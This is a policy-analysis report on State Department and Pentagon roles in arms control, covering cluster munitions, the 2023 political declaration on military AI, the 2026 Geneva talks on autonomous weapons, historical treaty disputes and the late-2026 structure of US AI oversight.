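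On 17 March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, condemned Iran for firing cluster munitions at Israel and called them "inherently indiscriminate". Human Rights Watch's *US Central Command Contradicts Cluster Munition Policy* (2026) pointed out that the United States still stockpiles them. Three days later the House members asked Hegseth why he was buying more and how the Army had measured the dud rate. By September the United States had disclosed plans for another transfer to Ukraine, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026), and Lithuania had become the first country to leave the convention.

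## Military AI diplomacy from 2023 to 2026

In February 2023 the State Department began asking other governments to endorse the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of rules for military AI. State's arms control officials ran the campaign, but the Pentagon had already written most of the rules for its own use. By September 2026 American diplomats in Geneva were deleting some of the same ideas from a draft that other governments hoped to turn into a treaty. No public source shows State and the Pentagon disagreeing in either case.

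### The Pentagon's own rules

The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Its policy on these weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it first issued in 2012 and revised on 25 January 2023.

The directive permits autonomous weapons. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not define the appropriate level or require a person to approve each target. Three senior Pentagon officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development starts and again before the services field them. The State Department has no part in these reviews, which the deputy secretary of defense can waive if the military need is urgent.

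In February 2020 the Pentagon had also adopted five ethical principles, under which all its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. A 2021 memorandum added six tenets for putting them into practice. One was to work with allies "to advance global norms grounded in shared values", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). So the Pentagon wanted to promote AI norms abroad before State launched the declaration.

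### How closely the texts match

The final version of the declaration dates from November 2023. The table compares each of nine of its ten measures with the closest Pentagon rule, using the full text in AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023). It omits the tenth, which says only that governments should make their armed forces adopt the principles.

| Declaration | Closest Pentagon rule | Main difference |
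|---|---|---|
| Take "proactive steps" to minimise unintended bias | "Deliberate steps" (2020 principles) | One word |
| Use methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation that defence staff can audit | Nearly the same list (2020 principles) | Almost none |
| Give each system "explicit, well-defined uses" | Same phrase (2020 principles) | None |
| Test each system for those uses throughout its life | Same (2020 principles); realistic tests (Directive 3000.09) | The declaration adds a check that self-learning systems keep their safety features |
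| Have safeguards, such as the ability to detect unintended consequences and switch a system off | Same abilities (2020 principles) | The Pentagon requires these abilities; the declaration gives them as examples |
| Make staff exercise "appropriate care" | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care" (2020 principles) | The declaration leaves out judgement here |
| Train the people who use AI or approve its use | Training for operators (Directive 3000.09) | The declaration adds automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily |
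| Have senior officials oversee "high-consequence applications" | Named officials approve new autonomous weapons at two stages (Directive 3000.09) | The declaration covers more systems but sets no procedure |
| Take steps "such as legal reviews" | Legal reviews of weapons (Directive 3000.09) | The declaration covers all military AI |

The first five rows follow the 2020 principles so closely that the drafters must have worked from the Pentagon's text.

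The declaration's measure on senior officials goes furthest beyond Pentagon policy. Directive 3000.09 covers only weapon systems, while the declaration asks senior officials to oversee any military AI whose use has serious consequences, which plausibly includes software that suggests targets to a human planner. The Washington Post has reported that the American military used an Anthropic chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*. A chatbot used this way would probably not need the directive's reviews, but it would be hard to argue that the declaration did not apply to it.

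### Two deletions in 2023

Bonnie Jenkins, State's under secretary for arms control, launched the declaration on 16 February 2023 at a summit on military AI in The Hague, three weeks after the Pentagon revised its directive. Under the first version, governments should "maintain human control and involvement" in every action critical to a decision on using nuclear weapons, but the November text does not mention nuclear weapons.

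The Pentagon had little reason to remove the nuclear clause. Its own Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 had promised to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Britain and France had made the same commitment jointly with the United States that year. In November 2024 President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, also agreed that humans should control such decisions. American policy had therefore not changed when the clause disappeared. State may have dropped it to attract more endorsements, since most of the governments it was approaching had no nuclear weapons.

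The other deletion drew less notice. In February the measure on staff had included the phrase "appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment", which echoed Directive 3000.09. By November the measure still mentioned appropriate care but not human judgement, and the final declaration mentions judgement only in the measure on training. On human judgement over the use of force, the issue that mattered most to opponents of autonomous weapons, State's final text was weaker than the Pentagon's own directive. It is not known who asked for the change.

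Neither department has said publicly who drafted the declaration. State launched it and collected the endorsements. Sasha Baker, the Pentagon's under secretary for policy, said that the declaration "builds on" the department's AI principles and its policies on autonomy in weapons (Vergun, 2023, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*). Most likely, the Pentagon supplied most of the substance and State adapted it for other governments.

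### Endorsements and working groups

By mid-November 2023, 47 states had endorsed the declaration, and by late 2024, 58 had. Russia and China did not join. Many of the endorsers were NATO members or other American partners whose armed forces already worked closely with the Pentagon.

The endorsing states first met in Maryland in March 2024 and set up three working groups. The assurance group dealt with testing and reliability, the accountability group dealt with the people who use the systems, and the oversight group dealt with national policy. Austria, Bahrain, Canada and Portugal helped the United States lead them. The groups let officials compare practices but had no power to inspect anyone. Endorsing states promised only to make their commitment public and release "appropriate information" about how they were carrying it out.

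### Constraint or export

The declaration arguably constrained the Pentagon. The Pentagon could rewrite its own principles at any time, but once the United States had recommended them to dozens of governments, a secretary of defense who dropped them would have to explain the change to allies. The declaration also covered more systems than Directive 3000.09. The endorsing states had agreed to refine the measures or add new ones, so the working groups could in principle have produced something stricter.

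There is a stronger case that State was promoting Pentagon policy abroad. The Pentagon was already committed to most of the text. It had named global norms as an aim in 2021, and it welcomed the declaration when other states endorsed it. Six of the ten measures contain the word "appropriate" or "appropriately", usually with no criteria an outsider could use to judge compliance. No measure would have made the Pentagon give up an existing or planned weapon.

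An October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, suggested that even the Pentagon's own AI rules bind it only weakly. The GAO surveyed ten officials, each responsible for a different AI project. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the 2021 tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. In February, the division that helps staff apply the tenets had filled only three of its ten authorized posts. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets were only a memorandum, without the force of a department instruction, according to KJZZ.

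The survey covered only a small share of the Pentagon's 300-plus AI projects, and some of those were at an early stage. Most teams surveyed had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets. Still, if Pentagon staff could treat their own department's rules as optional, a non-binding promise to other governments was unlikely to constrain them much.

The declaration may still have been worthwhile. If it led even a few other armed forces to test their AI systems properly, civilians and soldiers would be safer. But State did not have to overcome Pentagon resistance to achieve this.

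### The retreat since 2025

The Trump administration is not known to have withdrawn from the declaration, but it has not promoted it, and it is unclear whether the working groups still meet.

On 5 February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed a new statement of principles on military AI, but the United States and China did not. The summit was the third in a series that began in The Hague in 2023, and the United States had supported the documents from the first two. The A Coruña text was also voluntary, so a dislike of binding law cannot explain the refusal to endorse it.

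In April the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets without announcing it. Bloomberg obtained the document, which includes a new chapter on the future of targeting. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the document predicts a move from systems in which a person starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", but also that relying on AI alone would raise serious moral and legal problems. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide any. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

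On 5 June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump gave the secretary of war 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and told him to review it every year after that. The update was to ensure "the deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command". Trump did not tell the secretary to consult the State Department, although he required consultation or coordination with other agencies on many of the memorandum's other tasks. The secretary of state got one assignment, a strategy for working with allies against threats from foreign AI.

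Trump also rescinded Biden's memorandum on AI and national security, NSM-25, "and associated guidance". That guidance had barred agencies from using AI to take humans out of decisions on nuclear weapons. He ordered a classified annex to the new memorandum, so outsiders cannot tell whether an equivalent rule has replaced the old one. Congress had separately stated in the defence act for 2025 that carrying out a president's nuclear decisions should require human action.

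Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, said the order "could also herald a major change" in policy on autonomous weapons. It might also change little, since the existing directive already allows these weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued for a more modest update to the definitions. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a Senate panel had meanwhile approved its own rules.

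The deadline for the new directive was 3 September. The Pentagon had not released it by the end of that month, and no report of it had appeared by early December. The 2023 version still seems to be in force.

### The September session in Geneva

Members of the CCW have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. The United States has consistently opposed a treaty. At the December 2021 review conference, the Biden administration proposed spending two years on a non-binding "code of conduct", but the proposal received little support, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021).

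The United States' behaviour at the UN General Assembly has changed more. In December 2024 only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against a resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*. In November 2025 the United States joined Russia in voting against a similar resolution in the assembly's disarmament committee.

A CCW group of experts met in Geneva from 31 August to 4 September 2026 to finish a draft framework for autonomous weapons. The draft contained only recommendations, but it could become the starting point for a treaty. According to IANS's summary of a Washington Post report, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising it on the last day. The UN had switched off its cameras and observers had been told to leave. The two delegations had about ten legal experts each, nearly double the number in many others.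 Amendments came too quickly for small delegations to keep up, according to RTVI, a Russian-language outlet that also summarised the Post's report.

The Post based its account on documents and three people familiar with the talks. Human Rights Watch separately listed further cuts. Many of the ideas the two delegations removed also appear in American policy.

| Reportedly removed from the draft | American policy on the same point |
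|---|---|
| Weapons must operate in a "reliable" way | One of the 2020 principles; Trump's June memorandum also requires reliable AI |
| Weapons must operate in a "predictable" way | Directive 3000.09 requires tests that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions |
| Traceability, which helps to establish who was responsible for an error | One of the 2020 principles |
| Ethical considerations in the use of the weapons | The 2020 principles are themselves ethical principles |
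| References to design and development | Both Directive 3000.09 and the declaration cover these stages |
| Human review of targets that AI has identified | No general rule; Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate" human judgement |

Only the last row would clearly have added to the Pentagon's existing obligations. It could have required a person to check targets before an attack, which the directive does not. The Americans seem to have objected less to the ideas in the other rows than to putting them in an international text. The Pentagon interprets such wording for itself at home, but in an international text it could become a legal duty that other governments interpret. A lawyer might also reasonably object that the laws of war do not require every weapon to be "predictable", and that nobody had agreed on what the word meant.

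The revised draft keeps some of the language the Americans wanted removed. It still says that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, and it restricts systems that cannot operate within the laws of war. But it covers only international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, whereas the earlier draft referred to international law in general. That change could exclude human rights law.

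Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that, by the last day of the session, American and Russian opposition had raised doubts about any agreement on rules. On 22 September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States totally rejected attempts at global control of AI.

### Five years or one

On 22 October, 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy and led by Ireland, called for negotiations on a binding text. They proposed three sessions in 2027, totalling 25 days, with a draft protocol by the end of that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a blog summary of a Guardian report. Edwards (2026) reported in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that campaigners counted 130 countries in favour of a binding agreement and about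 a dozen against.

The United States answered in a working paper dated 4 November. It wanted the experts to spend five years on a non-binding text. Actualno, a Bulgarian news site that summarised Edwards's article, gives the main arguments:

- The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, so no new treaty is necessary.
- Governments can adopt non-binding rules faster and update them as technology changes.
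- A treaty would create separate legal regimes, because it would bind only the countries that ratified it.
- Nobody has shown that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate or excessively harmful, and used properly they can reduce the risk to civilians.

The third argument is serious, because a treaty that Russia and the United States refuse to join would not cover two of the countries most likely to use the weapons. Robert Bell of the NSC staff had made a similar point about landmines in 1997. The fourth is plausible for some weapons, such as a missile that can recognise a civilian vehicle and turn away. But the second, that a non-binding text would be quicker, is hard to reconcile with the American timetable. The United States asked for five years to write such a text, while the Irish group thought it could draft a binding protocol in one year. The United States had also refused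 to endorse the voluntary principles at A Coruña nine months earlier, which makes its enthusiasm for voluntary rules less convincing.

The conference opened on 16 November and was delayed immediately because Russia blocked the agenda. Russia demanded that observers speak only at the end, which no other state supported, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Delegates reached a compromise at 4.30 on the following Saturday morning, KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026) reported. Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on a weaker verb, which press reports give as "develop" or "elaborate" (Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* describes the dispute). The experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

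The United States avoided a mandate for a treaty but did not get its own proposal adopted. The period is two years instead of five, and Anews reports that the experts may still recommend a binding protocol. Under the consensus rule, the Americans and the Irish group could each veto the other's plan. The same rule will apply to whatever the experts recommend.

The Pentagon plans to have a new Autonomous Warfare Command operating more than a year before the Geneva experts are due to finish. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced plans for the headquarters on 30 September. It is meant to bring together the armed forces' scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that on 30 November, nine days after the Geneva conference ended, the officials in charge set 1 October 2027 as the command's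 start date. The officials also plan to ask Congress for new powers, and wrote that if Congress does not act, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

### Signs of disagreement

No public account from 2023 to 2026 describes State and the Pentagon disagreeing about military AI. Officials from both departments praised the declaration in 2023. State leads the American delegation in Geneva, which has long included Pentagon lawyers. The reports of the September session do not say which department the ten legal experts came from or who proposed the deletions. The State Department did not answer the Post's questions.

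The silence is weak evidence of agreement, especially after 2025, when the committees where the departments would have argued met less often. Some arms control officials may have wanted to keep the declaration alive or endorse the A Coruña text, but lost the argument or had no meeting at which to make it. Still, State has publicly defended the military's freedom of action, as it did on cluster munitions in 2008, and no leaked memorandum or resignation suggests that its leaders privately disagreed.

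Secretary of State Marco Rubio was also unlikely to argue for a treaty. In a speech shortly before the November conference, he warned against "quoting laws to men with swords", though he was not talking about autonomous weapons. He was national security adviser as well, so he ran the process that would have settled a dispute between State and the Pentagon.

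## How often the State Department prevailed, and under what conditions

Some of the seven cases contain more than one decision, so this section counts each decision separately. In November 1969, for example, Nixon gave up biological weapons, as State and ACDA wanted, but in the same order he kept the broad use of tear gas that ACDA wanted to limit. The seven cases yield 13 decisions, and two older nuclear disputes bring the total to 15.

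The older of the two was over nuclear tests. President Kennedy wanted to ban them all, but in 1963 he settled for the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which permits underground tests. In *Politics over Promise*, Miller (1984) explains that Kennedy could not persuade the Joint Chiefs to support a complete ban and did not think the Senate would approve one without them.

The other was over missiles that carry several warheads, each aimed at its own target. Gerard Smith ran ACDA and led the American delegation to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with the Soviet Union. He later regretted that the United States had never seriously tried to negotiate a ban on these missiles, largely, he thought, because the military had no interest in one. Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, and the Joint Chiefs strongly opposed a ban, and Nixon and Kissinger thought winning their support would require too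 much in return. Kissinger, by contrast, blamed the Soviets for the lack of a ban. The SALT I agreements of 1972 did not limit multiple warheads. By Miller's figures, the number of deployed American warheads doubled between 1971 and 1980, and the Soviet number tripled.

| Proposed limit | State and ACDA | Pentagon | Restraint position adopted? | Treaty | Limit in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
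| Ban on all nuclear tests, 1963 | Unclear | Chiefs against | In part | Ratified a partial ban | Holds |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | For | Laird for, Chiefs against | Yes | Ratified 1975 | Holds |
| Tear gas in war, 1969 | ACDA for, State divided | Against | No | Geneva Protocol ratified 1975 | Narrower use since 1975 |
| Multiple warheads, 1969–72 | ACDA's director for, by his later account | Against | No | Not in SALT I | None |
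| Missile defence tests, 1985 | For restraint in practice | Weinberger against | In part | Already a member | Ended 2002 |
| Halt to nuclear tests, 1993 | Secretary of state against, by a second-hand account | Against | Yes | None | Holds |
| Zero-yield test ban, 1995 | ACDA for, accounts of State differ | Perry for, other senior officials against | Yes | Signed, not ratified | Holds |
| Landmine policy, 1996 | Albright for | Army and Marines against | In part | None | Ban on persistent mines holds |
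| Ottawa treaty, 1997 | Albright for | Chiefs against | No | Not signed | None |
| Staying in the ABM Treaty, 2001 | Powell for more talks | Rumsfeld against | No | Left 2002 | None |
| Ban on cluster munitions, 2008 | Against | Against | No | Not signed | None |
| No mines outside Korea, 2014 and 2022 | Unknown | Unknown | In part | Ottawa treaty not signed | Ended 2025 |
| No cluster shells for Ukraine, 2023 | For, then against | Against | No | None | None |
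| Declaration on military AI, 2023 | For | For | In part: voluntary rules only | Endorsed | Not withdrawn, not promoted |
| Binding rules on autonomous weapons, 2026 | Against | No known disagreement with State | No | None yet | None |

Administrations adopted the restraint position in full in three of these 15 decisions, in part in five and not at all in seven. These totals don't show how often the State Department prevailed over the Pentagon, because six of the decisions involved no known dispute between them. In 1963 the recorded disagreement was between Kennedy and the Joint Chiefs. In 1993 the secretary of state reportedly sided with the Pentagon, but the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, persuaded Clinton otherwise. State and the Pentagon agreed about the cluster munitions treaty and, as far as is publicly known, about military AI. Neither department's advice on the landmine rules of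 2014 and 2022 has become public.

That leaves nine real disputes. The diplomats won two, over biological weapons and the zero-yield test ban. They got part of what they wanted in two more, over missile defence tests in 1985 and landmine policy in 1996, and lost the other five.

The secretary of defense agreed with the diplomats in both of their successes. No president adopted their full position against the secretary's wishes in any of the nine disputes.

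Without ACDA, State's record is even weaker, with one clear success in seven disputes, over biological weapons. State was divided over tear gas, and the best evidence on multiple warheads concerns ACDA's director, so neither dispute is much evidence of the department's own success. By August 1995, State reportedly preferred a test ban that allowed small tests.

The successes have at least lasted, though they covered weapons or tests that the military had learned to do without. The United States still observes both limits, even though it never ratified the test ban. Every later administration has also kept part of the 1996 landmine compromise, the restrictions on mines without a self-destruct mechanism.

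### Why two out of nine is not a success rate

State won two of the nine disputes (22%), or four (44%) if the two compromises count as wins. The nine were not picked at random, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of State's chance of winning the next dispute. Even with a random sample of nine, the usual 95% confidence interval around 22% would run from about 3% to 60%.

These disputes were famous enough to leave records, so they are not a random sample. Some also overlap. Clinton's two landmine decisions involved many of the same people and objections, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than two. Other disputes are missing. According to the Heritage Foundation, State opposed Pentagon efforts in the early Reagan years to stop complying with SALT II, a 1979 treaty that the United States had signed but not ratified. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the American withdrawal from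 the Open Skies Treaty and the treaty that created the International Criminal Court may have involved similar arguments, and including them could move the count either way.

Counting treaties instead would give a much more favorable result. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) lists 15 major arms control agreements, bilateral or multilateral, that the United States signed with the Soviet Union or Russia between 1963 and 2010. Congress approved 13 of them, most by huge margins. The Senate rejected the comprehensive test ban, and President Carter withdrew SALT II before a vote.

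Miller convincingly explains the high approval rate by arguing that the Joint Chiefs generally support a finished treaty because the government has already shaped it to satisfy them. For example, the Senate approved Kennedy's treaty by 80 votes to 19 after he had given up the complete ban the Chiefs opposed. The Chiefs' endorsement may therefore reflect how much the diplomats conceded before the treaty was signed.

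### Limits the Pentagon wanted

The Pentagon sometimes wanted a limit as much as State did, and occasionally more. Laird requested the review of biological weapons and proposed destroying old mustard gas, which State would not have raised. In 2008 Robert Gates promised to give up nearly all existing cluster munitions within ten years, while State's diplomats were defending the weapon abroad. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires human judgement over the use of force, a phrase that State's final declaration on military AI left out. State has also taken the less restrained side. According to Thomas Graham, it opposed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, and in 2026 its arms control officials publicly argued for renewed nuclear tests.

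Most of the limits the Pentagon set on itself protected something it valued more than what it gave up. Laird gave up biological weapons partly to save the chemical ones. Gates needed a concession to offer allies who were about to outlaw cluster munitions, and his policy let the military keep using them until a 2018 deadline. The Pentagon can also easily drop a limit it set itself. Patrick Shanahan, a later deputy secretary of defense, cancelled the deadline with a memorandum.

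### What the successes had in common

The idea that the State Department prevails when the Pentagon is divided fits the record best, provided the division reaches the secretary of defense. The secretary supported State's position in both of its successes and in none of its five defeats. Disagreement among the military services mattered less. In 1996 the services were split over landmines, and Clinton still let the Army and the Marines keep the ones they planned to use.

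The 1993 halt to nuclear tests is an exception to this rule, if the second-hand account is right that Clinton overruled a united Pentagon. He acted on the advice of O'Leary, whose department ran the weapons laboratories, rather than a diplomat. And if diplomats succeed only when the secretary of defense agrees with them, as the rule implies, the secretary might have got the same result without them.

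The State Department also tends to prevail more easily when the weapons have little military value. Scoville (1977) pointed out that no country had plans to put weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on the sea bed when treaties banned them there, although the bans did end design studies. Miller similarly complained about treaties covering weapons that nobody had much reason to use, including biological weapons. By contrast, American troops were using tear gas in Vietnam when Nixon refused to limit it, and Ukraine was running out of ordinary shells when Biden sent cluster munitions.

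But the Pentagon has fought to keep antipersonnel mines even though American forces have hardly used them since 1991. The ABM Treaty of 1972 is the opposite exception, since it restrained a large area of weapons technology that both the United States and the Soviet Union were pursuing. Military value is also hard to judge in advance, because the departments often disagree about it. In 1969 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs softened his case for biological weapons only at the meeting where Nixon was about to give them up.

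A president's commitment to an arms control measure is a poor predictor of whether the State Department will prevail. Kennedy wanted a complete test ban and Clinton wanted to eliminate landmines, but both gave way to the Joint Chiefs. Reagan cared little about the narrow reading of the ABM Treaty, yet his administration kept to it because he needed Congress to fund missile defence. Explaining the first two cases by saying that Kennedy and Clinton were not committed enough would be circular if the only way to judge a president's commitment is by whether he overruled the Chiefs.

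Allies in Congress were most useful when they controlled money. Sam Nunn could cut the missile defence budget, and his campaign protected the narrow reading. Patrick Leahy had most of the Senate behind a bill against new landmine deployments, but the United States still stayed out of the Ottawa treaty. A majority can refuse to fund a weapon or ban its export, but it cannot make a president join a treaty. Even control of money was not always enough, and in 2001 Carl Levin gave up his attempt to restrict missile defence tests.

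The State Department also seemed to do better when the military needed no exemption. Nobody asked to keep biological weapons for a particular war, whereas the United States failed to reach agreement in the Ottawa landmine talks because it wanted exemptions for Korea and for mixed antitank systems. Yet an exemption can also save an agreement, and Kennedy's test ban treaty passed because it allowed underground tests. The United States refused to join the cluster munitions convention even though the convention met the main American demand by letting members fight alongside countries that use the weapon. In 1995 some Pentagon officials asked for an exemption for small nuclear tests, and Clinton turned them down.

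With this many candidate conditions and only nine disputes, one condition could match the two successes by luck. If six unrelated conditions were each present in two of the nine disputes at random, the chance that at least one would match the successes exactly is about 16%. The secretary of defense's support could plausibly matter because he can tell a president that the country can do without the weapon. That is a better reason to take the condition seriously than the match.

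### What the military's support costs

Compensation has a long record as well. Kennedy promised the Chiefs an aggressive programme of underground tests, and Clinton gave the weapons laboratories money and new machines. Kreps and colleagues explain why presidents who want deep cuts have to pay more for them than others do. In their model, the president knows whether the other country will keep its side of a treaty, but most senators do not. Each politician's payoff is

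(1 − m) + g × m / (m + f)

where m is the share of national resources that the United States spends on its military, f is the other country's share, and g is how much the politician values international influence compared with consumption at home. A hawk has a high g and a dove a low one.

Suppose both countries spend 20%. If both cut to 10%, the balance between them stays the same and every American politician gains 0.1. If only the United States cuts, its share of influence falls from a half to a third, so a politician gains 0.1 but loses a sixth of g. Overall, a dove with a g of 0.3 gains 0.05, while a hawk with a g of 1.2 loses 0.1. The dove would therefore sign the treaty even if he knew the other country would cheat, so senators can't infer from his signature whether it will.

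A hawkish senator who has seen the same intelligence as the president can solve this problem. He would demand larger concessions to endorse a bad treaty than a good one, so his colleagues are reassured if he settles for modest ones, even though they know he gave his support in exchange for them. The concession is usually more military spending in an area the treaty does not cover.

The treaties of four presidents fit the argument reasonably well:

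- **Nixon, SALT I.** Laird and the Chiefs asked for new weapons at the last minute, and the administration agreed to invest in the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber. Kissinger later said it was determined to do this anyway. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 to 2.
- **Carter, SALT II.** The Chiefs came round fairly easily, but Nunn wanted the defence budget to grow by at least 4 to 5% a year after inflation, when Carter had asked for 3%. Carter announced about 4% in December 1979. Later that month the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and he withdrew the treaty.
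- **George W. Bush, the Moscow Treaty of 2002.** The Chiefs quickly endorsed its cuts in deployed warheads, and Bush offered senators almost nothing. No senator voted against it.
- **Obama, New START.** The treaty resembled Bush's but had a new inspection system. Obama promised $80 billion to modernise nuclear weapons, then raised the total to about $85 billion over ten years. Jon Kyl, who had organised the opposition to the test ban in 1999, withheld his support anyway. Another Republican, Bob Corker, endorsed the treaty, and it passed by 71 to 26.

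Four treaties are too few to isolate the effect of a president's reputation from everything else that changed. Between Bush's treaty and Obama's, relations with Russia worsened and the Senate became more partisan. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot distinguish partisan opposition from sincere hawkishness.

Compensating the Pentagon has not always been enough to secure an arms control agreement, nor has it always been necessary. Clinton's safeguards for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty won over the Joint Chiefs, but the Senate rejected the treaty. The 1998 landmine policy promised the Pentagon substitutes for its mines, but the United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. Nixon gave up biological weapons without offering the Chiefs any new programme in return. Kreps and colleagues conclude that the Chiefs' backing is necessary for ratification but not always enough.

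Even a successful bargain can leave less restraint than the treaty suggests. Scoville complained that when the government saved money on missile defences, it often spent it on offensive weapons. Nixon also appeased the hawks after SALT I by purging ACDA, which left it a weaker advocate for the next agreement.

### What the departments tell presidents

Records of 61 occasions between the Eisenhower and Carter administrations when a president considered using force provide little evidence that State gave more peaceful advice than the Pentagon. On nearly half of them, State and the Pentagon's civilians recommended about equally aggressive action. The Pentagon's civilians were more aggressive on 30% and State on 25%, a difference that could be due to chance.

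The departments differed more in what they talked about. State's officials talked more about the other country's politics, such as its leader's support at home, while the military talked more about forces and weapons. State's officials also expressed about 12% more uncertainty than officials from other agencies, partly because politics is harder to observe than the number of tanks.

Diplomats may be at a disadvantage in arms control because the Pentagon's predictions can be more specific than theirs. In 1996 the secretary of defense could say that thousands of soldiers would die in Korea without landmines. The case for the treaty rested partly on how Russia and China would eventually respond to a ban, which nobody could estimate with the same confidence. A president might reasonably give more weight to the secretary's warning because it was specific, even if it was no more reliable.

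Officials may also be more loyal to their departments in arms control than in crises. A president follows a crisis closely and can dismiss an adviser who slants the facts, but a treaty can spend years in committees he never attends. Miller observed that few offices in the Pentagon have anything to gain from arms control, and that each organisation tries to protect its own interests when the government prepares a proposal.

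Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Advisors* that leaders also decide how much influence their advisers have by designing the process. Under the first President Bush, a small committee called the "un-group" did most of the real work on arms control. It supported Secretary of State James Baker during negotiations and could make decisions on the spot. When ACDA's director attended, he outranked everyone else but, according to the Stimson Center's *Does the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency Have a Future?*, had little influence.

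In the nine disputes, the Pentagon's position was easier to predict than State's. Most of the military usually wanted to keep its weapons and its freedom to test them, and the main uncertainty was whether the secretary of defense would agree. State was sometimes divided or late, and on cluster munitions it took the Pentagon's side. ACDA advocated limits more consistently than State, at least on nuclear tests and tear gas. It stopped being a separate agency in 1999.

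## Whether the record carries over to AI safety policy

In all nine disputes between the diplomats and the Pentagon, the government owned the weapon or planned to buy it. Private companies own frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, and sell them mainly to civilians. The State Department also does not clearly lead on AI. Treasury speaks for the United States about its talks with China, and the director of national intelligence runs the White House's new task force, which includes the Pentagon.

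### Who holds authority in late 2026

On 4 October 2026 President Trump, who prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI, announced the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) lists four leaders:

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence
- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering
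- Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office

*Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, though other reports do not confirm this. Neither list includes anyone from the State Department.

The force has until about 1 February 2027 to report on AI's risks and recommend how far the government should oversee the technology. It will also review how agencies find out about AI hacks and failures. Trump has not said what powers the force will have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*. Clayton expects oversight to develop through discussion, as it did in finance, and plans to look at what Congress might do.

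Five days before creating the force, Trump signed an accord with the heads of six AI companies on how they would police themselves. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026) and to begin a regular dialogue. Bessent has been its main American spokesman. On 10 November he said the two countries would share testing methods (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Ten days later he announced that Trump and Xi, meeting in Shenzhen, had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.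 The State Department's part in any of this is unclear.

Bessent described the Shenzhen agreement in two ways, both quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first said humans should take part in "any military decisions" AI makes, which would arguably stop a drone from choosing its own target. He then said no "major military operation" should begin without a human, which would let a commander start an operation and have machines choose the targets. China's state news agency reported only a general remark by Xi about keeping AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That same week, American diplomats in Geneva were resisting a mandate for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

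### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's main power over frontier AI comes from its contracts. In early 2026 it wanted access to Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful uses". Anthropic objected to two, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. After talks failed, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced on 27 February that he was designating the company a supply chain risk, and he issued the formal decision on 3 March. The United States attacked Iran the day after his announcement, reportedly using an Anthropic chatbot to help identify targets.

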